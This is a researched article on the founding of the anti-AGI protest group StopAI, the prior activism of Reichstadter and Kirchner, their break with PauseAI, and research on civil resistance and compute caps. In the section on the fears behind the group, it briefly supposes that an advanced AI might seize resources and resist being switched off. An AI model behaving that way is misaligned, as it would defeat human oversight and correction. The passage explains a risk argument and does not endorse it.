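# The founding of StopAI in 2024 and the earlier activism of its founders

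## Who founded StopAI and what the group wanted

StopAI (also written "Stop AI") is a small protest group formed in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 to seek a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Its best-known founders are Sam Kirchner, who had earlier campaigned under the name No AGI, and Guido Reichstadter, who had protested over climate change and abortion rights. The group became known for blocking the entrances of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and for its members' willingness to go to jail for it.

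StopAI's members lived in Oakland and protested in San Francisco, and reports place the group in either city. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, from December 2025, says the group consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner had moved to the Bay Area from Seattle and Reichstadter from Miami. The group was never large. In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a critic of the movement, cites a press count of four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. She describes a loose volunteer effort without the wealthy donors who support much of the work on AI risk.

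### The ban

In a press release of 16 April 2025, Stop AI (2025) demanded that governments permanently ban the development of AGI and shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI. The group's undated programme, the *Stop AI Proposal*, contains the fullest version of the demand.

StopAI quotes two definitions of AGI from OpenAI: systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and systems that are "generally smarter than humans". StopAI's own definition in the Proposal is an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. Superintelligence, which the Proposal calls "digital AI god", is AI that far exceeds human abilities. StopAI expected AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly, so it often treated the two as a single danger in its statements and later called for a ban on superintelligence by name.

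Nobody had built AGI in that sense by 2024, but StopAI's proposed ban covered products already on sale. Under the Proposal, governments would destroy all existing "general-purpose" models at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and forbid new ones. StopAI reasoned that a general-purpose model can learn tasks it wasn't programmed to do, and so might in principle come to automate AI research itself.

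To make the line enforceable, StopAI proposed capping the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. It first set the cap at 10^25, roughly its figure for GPT-4. Because better algorithms get more out of each step, it then proposed lowering the cap to 10^12 for anything built on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. The Proposal compares this to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs. That comparison confuses a total with a speed, since Watson could perform 10^12 operations in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw almost every neural network in use. StopAI accepted much of this consequence. It wanted larger systems phased out gradually, but wrote that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

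StopAI also wanted governments to disband companies devoted to general-purpose AI and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It proposed a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI, open only to people who believed that controlling an AGI is impossible. The group wanted to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work. It said it did not necessarily want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

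The Proposal is imperfect evidence of what the founders wanted at the start. One passage refers to 2024 as the present, but others cite o3, which OpenAI revealed on 20 December 2024, so someone revised the text after the group's first blockades. According to Weiss-Blatt, the original StopAI website set the danger line at 10^23 operations, one hundredth of the first cap in the Proposal, and a since-deleted version of the Proposal set life imprisonment as the penalty for exceeding 10^25. By the time she wrote, in late 2025, dozens of models had exceeded 10^25.

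### The fear behind it

According to the argument that AGI could cause human extinction, a system more capable than people would pursue whatever aims its training had given it, and engineers have no dependable way to make those aims match human values. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so such a system could compete with people for resources and resist being switched off even if nobody had built it to be hostile. Morgan (2026), in a profile of the movement for the magazine UnHerd, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration: an AGI told to maximise the number of paperclips does so even if that means eliminating humanity. If the system could also improve its own design, people might have little time to correct a mistake. Speaking to KQED outside OpenAI in February 2025, Kirchner argued that nobody can prove that something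 smarter than humans will stay safe forever, and he pointed to the less intelligent species that humans have driven to extinction.

Experts disagree about all of this, including what the danger would look like and how likely it is. Some regard extinction by AI as close to fantasy, some regard it as nearly inevitable, and others worry more about people misusing AI for war or to spread disease. In its press releases, StopAI relies on a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, from which it took a 19 per cent chance that AGI would cause human extinction. The releases also quote Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, as "kind of fifty fifty" on human survival, but KQED reports that he put the chance of AI wiping people out at 20 per cent. The wide gap between Hinton's two estimates suggests how uncertain such figures are.

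### Rallies and sit-ins

Describing StopAI's methods requires the term "direct action", which means protest that tries to obstruct the thing it opposes. If fifty people hold a permitted rally on the pavement outside an AI company, employees can still walk past them to work, so the rally can succeed only by changing the mind of someone such as an employee, a voter or a legislator. If six people instead sit down across the door and refuse to move, nobody can get in that way until the police clear them, so they hinder the company even if they persuade no one.

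The sit-in is also civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a cause by people who are prepared for arrest. Direct action and civil disobedience often overlap, but either can occur alone. A lawful strike is direct action without disobedience. Reichstadter committed civil disobedience when he climbed a bridge in Washington in June 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, but this was not direct action because it did nothing to hinder the court. Civil resistance is a broader term for a sustained campaign of nonviolent disruption meant to force concessions from those in power. StopAI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization", which commits it to such a campaign.

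### PauseAI

Both founders came to StopAI from PauseAI, an older and larger protest network. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand technology leaders and experts signed it, including Elon Musk, but the companies did not stop. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht and named it after the letter's demand. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the network held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest funder.

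PauseAI grew into a set of national and local groups. Its American organisation, PauseAI US, is legally separate. Its leader is Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and had worked on animal welfare. PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI, less than three weeks before its joint protest with Kirchner.

In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office, opposing military AI and AGI* (February 2024), Elmore said her group wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Such a pause could last for decades, but it would end once AGI was shown to be safe. StopAI held that no experiment can ever show that an AGI will remain safe. If that is right, the condition can never be met and the pause has to be permanent. In practice, the demands for a conditional pause and a permanent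 one were close enough that their supporters could protest together. StopAI's founders split from PauseAI over lawbreaking, which PauseAI forbids.

### Who counts as a founder

Most accounts name Kirchner and Reichstadter as StopAI's founders. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, says they founded the group in 2024, and so does Goldman. PauseAI US, which had no reason to flatter either man, names the same two in a statement that appears in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*. StopAI's own April 2025 press release lists only these two as co-founders. One report, TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, calls Reichstadter "the founder", but it is about his hunger strike and is weak evidence that Kirchner was not also a founder.

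Derek Allen's status as a founder is less certain. Stop AI (2025), in a release of 24 July for another protest at OpenAI, named Reichstadter, Allen and Kirchner as co-founders. Most of the wording repeats the April release, so Allen's name looks like a deliberate addition. He was already active by then. Police had detained him with Reichstadter at OpenAI's doors on 22 February 2025, and Weiss-Blatt lists him among the defendants in the trial that followed the group's blockades. KALW (2026), a San Francisco radio station, described a new recruit moving in with "the three core members" in June 2025, which matches the number of co-founders in the July release. None of this shows that Allen helped found the group the year before. He may have been involved from early on without being a public face of the group, or the others may have given him the title later to recognize his work. The evidence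 for Kirchner and Reichstadter is much stronger because it comes from the group, its rivals and the press.

In October 2024 Remmelt Ellen wrote publicly on StopAI's behalf and referred to "my co-organizers Sam and Guido", which implies that he ran the campaign as their equal. Morgan, writing in 2026, describes him as an adviser. An organiser is not necessarily a founder, and the 2025 press releases do not give Ellen that title. Wynd Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, were both prominent in later coverage but joined after the group had formed. Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, joined after meeting Kirchner and Reichstadter at a protest, and Hall joined in June 2025.

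### From February to October 2024

Reports date StopAI's founding to 2024 but don't agree on a day or month. In February the press still identified Kirchner as the founder of No AGI, and by 12 September he and Reichstadter were blocking a road, so the group formed between those dates.

- 12 February: PauseAI US and No AGI protest together outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reports dozens of protesters, who object to AGI and to OpenAI's removal of a ban on military use from its terms of service.
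- May: PauseAI holds protests in several cities, London and San Francisco among them, according to a Wired report carried in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*
- Later that spring or summer, or possibly sooner: Reichstadter, who has met Kirchner through PauseAI, comes to San Francisco, and the two start StopAI.
- 12 September: StopAI blocks the road in front of OpenAI.
- 24 September: StopAI blocks the entrance to OpenAI.
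- 14 October: *For Humanity*, a podcast about the risk of extinction from AI, releases an interview with Kirchner under the title "Go to Jail to Stop AI".
- 21 October: StopAI blocks OpenAI's entrance again, in a sit-in that its organisers have announced beforehand.

VentureBeat and The Decoder covered the February protest when it happened, and their reports show Kirchner and Elmore as allies before either had a reason to change their account. Weiss-Blatt compiled the dates of the September and October blockades for Techdirt more than a year later, from the charges that Kirchner and Reichstadter faced.

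Most of the longer accounts date from after 21 November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices for fear that Kirchner might attack its staff. StopAI had expelled him that week over an alleged assault on another member, and he then disappeared. Journalists who profiled the group afterwards were looking for an explanation, so details from 2024 that might once have seemed minor could now look like warnings. PauseAI US published its account of the split around the same time, when it had a strong motive to distance itself from StopAI. Transformer quotes that statement, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Morgan's account is more useful because she interviewed Reichstadter and still gives much the same reason for the break.

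The founders' own statements, though made to win support, are the best evidence of what they believed. Some are becoming harder to find. The host of *For Humanity* withdrew the October 2024 interview after Kirchner vanished, and Techdirt quotes it from a copy that Weiss-Blatt, one of the movement's sharpest critics, had already downloaded. Neither Kirchner nor Reichstadter is among StopAI's later leaders. The group says it removed both in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes.

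## Guido Reichstadter's civil resistance before AI

Before he turned to AI activism, Guido Reichstadter spent about twenty years in the jewellery trade in Florida. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes him as the former owner of a jewellery business. In June 2022 he said he worked as a contractor and could rearrange his jobs to make time for protests, according to DCist (2022), a local Washington news site. He has said he holds master's degrees in mathematics and physics, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

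By his own account, Reichstadter first defied the government in 2003. He told the left-wing news programme Democracy Now! that a conservative evangelical upbringing helped lead him to join the Marines straight after high school. At university he read about the history of American intervention abroad and turned against it. He was a reservist when the United States prepared to invade Iraq, and he says he refused to train or deploy and told the Marines they could release him or jail him. In 2026 he compared that refusal to his later protests, because in both he had refused to go along with something he thought wrong and had accepted the penalty.

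The next reports of his activism are from 2022, although Dawson already called him a "long-time activist" that June in *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*.

### From the mayor's office to the Supreme Court

In April 2022 Reichstadter held a 14-day hunger strike outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to press her to declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard (2025) and Morgan mention the strike only in passing, years later, and it is unclear how the mayor responded. A hunger strike obstructs nobody and need not break any law. If it works, it works by shaming its target or drawing in other people.

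His next cause was abortion. In May 2022 the press published a leaked draft showing that the Supreme Court was ready to overturn Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that established a nationwide right to abortion. Reichstadter, who worked with the protest group Rise Up 4 Abortion Rights, went to Washington. On 6 June he jumped over the barricades outside the court and chained himself by the neck to the security fence. Anti-abortion protesters heckled him for about 15 minutes until police cut the chain and arrested him, Euronews (2022) reported. *Abortion Rights Activist Chains Himself to Fence Outside SCOTUS* (Petrizzo, 2022) quotes a friend at the scene who called his action "civil disobedience". The protest did not hinder the court's work, and the justices issued their ruling less than three weeks later.

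### Twenty-eight hours on the bridge

The court overturned Roe on the morning of Friday 24 June, the same morning that Reichstadter climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge. The bridge, then less than a year old, carries South Capitol Street over the Anacostia River about a mile from the court. Reichstadter told Dawson that "any reasonably fit person" could climb its arches, and he estimated that the climb took about 15 minutes. His only bottle of water rolled off the bridge when he reached the top, and the police would not return it.

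Reichstadter unrolled a long green banner and set off green smoke, using the colour of the abortion rights movement in Latin America. NBC4 Washington's *Pro-Abortion-Rights Protester Slept on Frederick Douglass Bridge* also describes a yellow flag reading "Don't tread on my uterus" and reports that he demanded that Congress protect abortion access in federal law. The city closed the bridge, and emergency crews inflated a large air cushion on the roadway in case he fell. According to DCist, up to 77,000 commuters usually cross the bridge each day, but that number matches a 2007 figure for the older bridge it replaced, so it may not reflect 2022 traffic.

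Reichstadter spent much of the day broadcasting from his phone to an audience that reached tens of thousands. One session lasted almost four hours and ranged from Latin American politics to the novels of Ursula K. Le Guin. City residents joined to ask how he would get down, recommend a lawyer and offer him water. One viewer advised him to stop talking because it was dehydrating him. He slept on a flat part of the arch, wrapped in the banner, and said he could leave through a hatch whenever he liked. In his last broadcast he quoted "Power concedes nothing without a demand" from an 1857 speech by Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist after whom the city had named the bridge.

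Police arrested him when he came down, and he spent the rest of the weekend in jail. On Monday, about a dozen supporters gathered outside the courthouse to call for his release. Four years later, he said in Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026) that local community leaders had persuaded him to end the protest by telling him how badly he had disrupted traffic.

Accounts of the climb disagree on three points:

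- **The start.** Dawson reports that Reichstadter went up at 9:30 a.m. and heard the ruling from the arch. The court announced it shortly after 10. But Dawson also quotes him as saying that he climbed in reaction to the ruling, and DCist and NBC4 Washington both put the climb after it. Fox News' *Washington D.C. man climbs bridge to protest Supreme Court* gives a start of about 11 a.m., with the cushion in place by noon. A start after the ruling is more likely, since the crews would hardly have waited two and a half hours to protect a man on an arch.
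- **The end.** DCist has him coming down in mid-morning on Saturday after 28 hours, which would put the start at about 6 a.m. on Friday, hours before the ruling. Dawson and NBC4 Washington say Saturday afternoon. That fits the 28 hours whether he began at 9:30 or at 11.
- **The height.** Fox News gave the arch as 70 feet in 2022. Reports of his second climb in 2026 agree on 168 feet, which Common Dreams measures from the river. The higher figure has more support, though the outlets may have copied it from one another.

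Reichstadter received a suspended sentence of 90 days in jail for unlawful entry, with 18 months' probation and a $50 fine, according to court records cited by The Washington Times (2026). Koch (2026), in *Anti-war protester hauled down from 168-foot DC bridge after 6-day stunt*, reports the same sentence and adds that Reichstadter pleaded guilty.

### "A bargaining position"

While Reichstadter was on the arch, hundreds of people were demonstrating outside the Supreme Court. He told his viewers that this was not enough, because at an ordinary protest you "hold a sign and then you go home". He wanted people to nonviolently occupy the streets of Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and to stay until government and business could no longer function. He said this would give them "a bargaining position".

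The argument is that protest is a form of negotiation. A government can ignore a rally because it will be over by evening regardless. An occupation disrupts the government every day, and the protesters can offer to end the disruption in return for what they want. This offer gives them leverage only if the disruption is serious, can continue for a long time, and affects somebody able to grant the demand.

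The climb met none of these conditions very well. It lasted a little over a day and burdened commuters and nearby residents, who had no say over abortion law. Reichstadter told Dawson that he was there "to call the population into action" and did not claim that one man on a bridge could force Congress to act, so the climb is better judged as an attempt at recruitment. The evidence that it recruited anyone is anecdotal. A supporter from Hawaii told DCist that her father had joined a street protest for the first time because of the climb. Other people, some of whom may have shared Reichstadter's views, complained online about the traffic. The mass occupation did not happen, and Congress passed no law restoring the right to abortion.

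He tried again in May 2026, spending five days on the same bridge to protest against the war with Iran and the development of AI. In Fox News' *DC bridge protester reveals reason behind his 24-hour occupation*, he said he planned to stay "until the war is ended". His water ran out after two days, and he came down in heavy rain with the war still going on. This time police reopened the road beneath him for much of the protest, with some lanes closed, and Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge* (2026) describes periodic traffic jams. During the climb he wrote that "one man on a bridge is relatively powerless" and that power lay in a collective refusal to obey. When Democracy Now! asked whether he had succeeded, he answered that "doing what's right is the success", a standard of conscience that a protest can meet without gaining any bargaining position.

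### The organisation he planned

In June 2022 Reichstadter said he would form an organisation once he was out of jail, "dedicated to highly disruptive, outrageous, nonviolent, illegal, civil disobedience and direct action" to restore abortion rights. Later profiles mention no such group, and the plan may have gone no further. StopAI, the first organisation he is known to have founded, had a different cause but used methods close to those he had described from the bridge.

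There is little record of the next eighteen months. Fortune (2026) refers to his "long history of civil disobedience", but the protests before StopAI that reporters describe all took place in 2022 or earlier. Probation may be part of the reason. Even if the court had sentenced him in the week he came down, 18 months of probation would have lasted until the end of 2023, and another arrest in that time could have put him in jail for the suspended term.

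Reichstadter says he first worried about AI some 25 years ago, as a student, when people he knew of expected AGI to be perhaps hundreds of years away. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded him that AGI might be close. Zhou says he moved to San Francisco in 2022, but Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that he moved in 2024 to begin organising against AI, and Morgan also gives 2024. The later date is more credible and fits with his meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI.

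### Where the theory comes from

Reichstadter's argument resembles one that the American political scientist Gene Sharp set out in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp held that rulers have little power of their own. They depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers to carry out their orders, and they fall if enough of these people stop. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action in three classes:

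- 54 methods of protest and persuasion, such as marches, vigils and the display of flags;
- 103 methods of noncooperation, such as strikes, boycotts and the refusal to pay taxes;
- 41 methods of intervention, such as sit-ins, hunger strikes, occupations and the obstruction of roads or doorways.

One determined person can carry out some of the interventions, and most of Reichstadter's protests in 2022 were of this kind. Strikes and tax boycotts need many people, and Sharp's account of how rulers lose power depends mainly on such noncooperation.

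There is no good evidence that Reichstadter took his ideas from Sharp. In a video from the bridge he said "Civil resistance works" and told viewers to "learn about it". The phrase closely resembles the title of the best-known study in the field, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, but he named no study or author. StopAI's website claims that history shows nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate, also without a citation in the passage that Morgan quotes. Reichstadter may have learned of the research second-hand. Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, made it popular among activists, and in 2026 he shared a post by one of its founders, Roger Hallam. But he shared it four years after the bridge video, so it is not evidence of what he had read by 2022.

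### Success rates, and the case against them

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published *Why Civil Resistance Works* as an article in 2008 and as a book in 2011. They compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. In the book, they counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. According to the article, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

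Chenoweth and Stephan explained the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly by their size. More people are able and willing to join a strike than a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 members, about four times as many as the average violent one. A large and varied movement is also more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police and soldiers, who then become reluctant to attack it. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In 2020 Chenoweth acknowledged two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned against treating the figure as a law. In the United States it would mean nearly 12 million people, while StopAI had about twenty.

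One problem with comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns is that their methods were not assigned at random. People may choose peaceful protest where a regime is already weak and take up arms where it crushes every demonstration, in which case the regime's weakness would explain part of the difference in outcomes. The line between the two types is also blurred. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), studied 103 countries without democratic government between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), also disputed Chenoweth and Stephan's selection of cases.

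Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth calculated that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done far worse. Governments had learned to respond more cleverly, and campaigns had become smaller. Chenoweth also thought that movements relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience. This supports Reichstadter's complaint about people who hold a sign and go home. The rest of the research supports him less, because the successful campaigns had crowds before they had leverage, while he was using disruption to try to attract a crowd.

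### Does disruption put people off?

Public reaction matters to a small group that needs recruits. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied how people respond to protest in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), which reports six experiments in which participants read about or watched protests of varying severity. Participants supported movements less when they blocked highways or damaged property than when the same movements protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier political views.

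Other experiments suggest that disruptive protest can benefit groups that don't take part in it. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told 2,772 participants about climate and animal rights movements. People supported a moderate group more when the movement also contained a group with radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed a panel of people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. If the same holds for AI, StopAI's blockades might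 have helped PauseAI more than StopAI, even though PauseAI wanted nothing to do with them.

These studies measure opinion over days or weeks, not whether a movement achieves its goals. A disruptive group can be unpopular and still force an issue onto the agenda. It can also provoke new restrictions, which an opinion survey would miss. Drilled, a climate news outlet, argues that hostile reactions to road blockades and similar protests helped bring about Britain's recent anti-protest laws, though this is a journalistic argument about one country.

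### From toppling a government to banning a technology

Chenoweth and Stephan's figures, even if they are right, cover only attempts to remove a government or break free of one. They exclude campaigns for reform within an existing state, such as the American civil rights movement. Reichstadter has cited that movement, arguing that the arrests of schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 led directly to the Civil Rights Act. It is a closer precedent for StopAI, which also wants legislation. But the Birmingham protesters were objecting to an injustice they lived under, and the segregated shops they boycotted depended on their business. StopAI was asking people to make sacrifices over a danger that most of them had never experienced.

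Sharp's theory also depends on protesters having some cooperation to withdraw. A dictator needs the obedience of the general population, whereas an AI company needs engineers, investors, chips, electricity and paying customers, none of which a handful of activists supply. A strike by the company's researchers would be much closer to what Sharp had in mind. In StopAI's favour, only a few companies were building the most advanced systems, so a campaign might need to win over far fewer people than a revolution does.

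A permanent ban on AGI would then have to hold in every country with enough computers to build it, whereas a campaign against a ruler is over when the ruler leaves. The movement against nuclear power gives some idea of the difficulty. In 1975 tens of thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the authorities eventually abandoned the plant. But Germany did not shut its last reactors until 2023, and France, just across the Rhine from Wyhl, still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

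## Sam Kirchner, No AGI and the break with PauseAI

Sam Kirchner was in his mid-twenties when he began protesting against AGI, nearly twenty years younger than Reichstadter. He had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering, according to Techdirt, and had worked as an electrical technician and then as a DoorDash delivery driver. KQED reports that he had also studied neuroscience. Nobody has reported any activism by him before his AI protests.

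Still less is known about Derek Allen, whom StopAI later listed as a third co-founder. Reporters have not described his occupation or any earlier activism, and the first protest where they name him is the February 2025 blockade.

No AGI was hardly an organisation. Transformer traces StopAI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media, and PauseAI US describes No AGI as a name under which Kirchner ran accounts and organised protests. VentureBeat called it a "political group" led by Kirchner but mentioned no other member. Kirchner kept using the name after StopAI began, and in November 2025 he announced from his No AGI account on X that he was no longer part of StopAI.

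### The protest of 12 February 2024

No AGI's best-documented protest was held jointly with PauseAI US outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on Monday 12 February 2024. PauseAI US did most of the organising. The protest ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., when employees were leaving for the day, and the protesters urged OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI. VentureBeat, which interviewed both organisers, reported that dozens of people attended.

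In its announcement of the protest, PauseAI (2024) cited two events from the month before. On 10 January, OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing the change. A week later, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The organisers demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and accept no military clients.

The Decoder reported that the Pentagon work was on cybersecurity, and OpenAI's new policy still forbade customers to develop weapons with its products. But the organisers objected to the reversal as much as to the work itself. They argued that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical boundaries "out of convenience". Elmore gave VentureBeat a second example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and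 he was back within days. Elmore concluded that OpenAI's policies did not restrict the company and that regulation had to come from outside.

Both organisers could agree on all of this, but they differed over AGI itself. Elmore was willing to accept it once it was safe, while Kirchner told VentureBeat he wanted people to understand that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place".

### Work, meaning and emulated brains

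Kirchner's main objection in February was what he called "the psychological threat". He argued that an AGI that did everything for everyone would leave people without jobs, which give many people much of the meaning in their lives. PauseAI included the argument in its announcement and said it holds "even if AGI doesn't kill us". The announcement also misquoted OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, not "all" of it. Under OpenAI's definition some jobs might remain, although Kirchner expected AGI to take those too.

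Research on unemployment gives the argument some support. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), followed German workers over several years and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. But Andrew Clark, in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more people around them were also out of work. If nobody had a job, having none might carry little shame. Kirchner allowed for this possibility when he said that people derive meaning from work "in our current society".

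As an alternative to AGI, Kirchner proposed whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into a computer. He said this "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe three stages in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see its cells and their connections, turn the scans into a model of how each cell affects the others, and then run the model. A sufficiently accurate model should think and behave like the original person. It would therefore start with human values, which AI developers have to train into their systems.

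Brain emulation was very far off. In October 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts. Emulation also fits poorly with Kirchner's worry about people losing work. An employer could copy an emulated engineer a thousand times and run the copies faster than any living person can think, so people could lose their jobs to emulations as they could to AGI.

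StopAI's programme does not mention emulation, but one sentence closely follows what Kirchner told VentureBeat: "We believe human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence." By the time of the group's first blockades, Kirchner was talking mostly about death. In the *For Humanity* interview of October 2024, he predicted that people would either be dead "pretty soon" or hand over control to AI, which would ensure their later extinction. In another interview, which Weiss-Blatt quotes without a date, he called extinction "our primary concern".

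This was a change of emphasis, since the February announcement had already warned of the end of humanity. He also kept the earlier argument. According to a Wired report copied into *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*, a 2024 StopAI press release quoted him as saying that life would not be worth living if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took their jobs.

### A ban or a pause

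Kirchner's two fears, that AGI would make human work pointless and that it would cause human extinction, support a permanent ban in different ways. Proof that AGI is safe, PauseAI's condition for ending a pause, would not address the first fear, because a perfectly obedient AGI could still do everyone's job. It would address the fear of extinction, so a permanent ban on that ground also requires the claim that nobody can ever show an AGI to be safe.

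StopAI made that claim because no experiment can prove that AGI will stay safe. The same is true of vaccines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which society allows on evidence that the risk is low. PauseAI could ask for the same kind of evidence about AGI. StopAI's best answer is that people could not learn from their own extinction as they do from a plane crash, so the acceptable risk would have to be extraordinarily small. That argument supports a very long pause, but it supports a permanent one only if no future method, including mathematical proof, could ever bring the risk low enough.

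A permanent ban would also give up any benefits that depended on AGI, which a pause would only postpone. In response to the hope that AGI could cure cancer or fix climate change, Stop AI said that these benefits don't justify building it without proof of lasting safety.

In the same 2024 press release, Kirchner played down the distance between the two positions. He said that people in the technology industry might see PauseAI as radical, but that ordinary people would not consider either PauseAI or a complete stop to AGI radical. StopAI's programme cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 per cent wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Neither question covered destroying AI products that people were already using.

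### What the computing limits would have covered

StopAI's first website warned of doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its programme later proposed an immediate ban above 10^25, a threshold 100 times higher. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. The six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations by this rule.

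| Model | Released | Training operations (approx.) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | Yes | Yes |

The lower number would have covered Meta's Llama 3 8B, a free model small enough to run on a good laptop. It was also a poor forecast, because GPT-3 had exceeded it four years before StopAI existed without starting the runaway self-improvement the website warned of. According to Weiss-Blatt, the group dropped the prediction at some point.

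A limit of 10^25 would have allowed all of these models except GPT-4 and affected only a handful of companies in 2024. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but developers of models above it face extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reports, rather than a ban.

### Why they split

PauseAI and No AGI already disagreed about the goal in February 2024 but still protested together. They could not agree, however, on whether to break the law.

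PauseAI US set out its rules in a statement in November 2025. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any on-site security staff when planning each protest. They check the signs and reject any that might suggest violence, such as those with pictures of blood, and they assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The purpose, according to the statement, is "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". The international PauseAI has a code of conduct that also requires members to obey the law, Morgan reports. PauseAI US says the February protest met its standards, though it may not have had all these rules in place by then.

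StopAI's founders disagreed with PauseAI over obstruction and, at least officially, not over violence. They wanted permission to obstruct, while PauseAI's rules forbid blocking even part of a pavement. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), Remmelt Ellen wrote for StopAI that "We refuse to work with any activist who has other plans" than peaceful ones.

The accounts of how it ended differ mostly in who did the leaving:

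- **PauseAI US (November 2025)** says its leaders did not allow Kirchner and Reichstadter to carry out illegal direct actions, and that the two founded StopAI for this reason.
- **Elmore (April 2026)** told Goldman "I kicked them out", and also gave lawbreaking as the cause.
- **Morgan (February 2026)**, who interviewed Reichstadter, writes that he and Kirchner met through PauseAI and apparently bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not permit.

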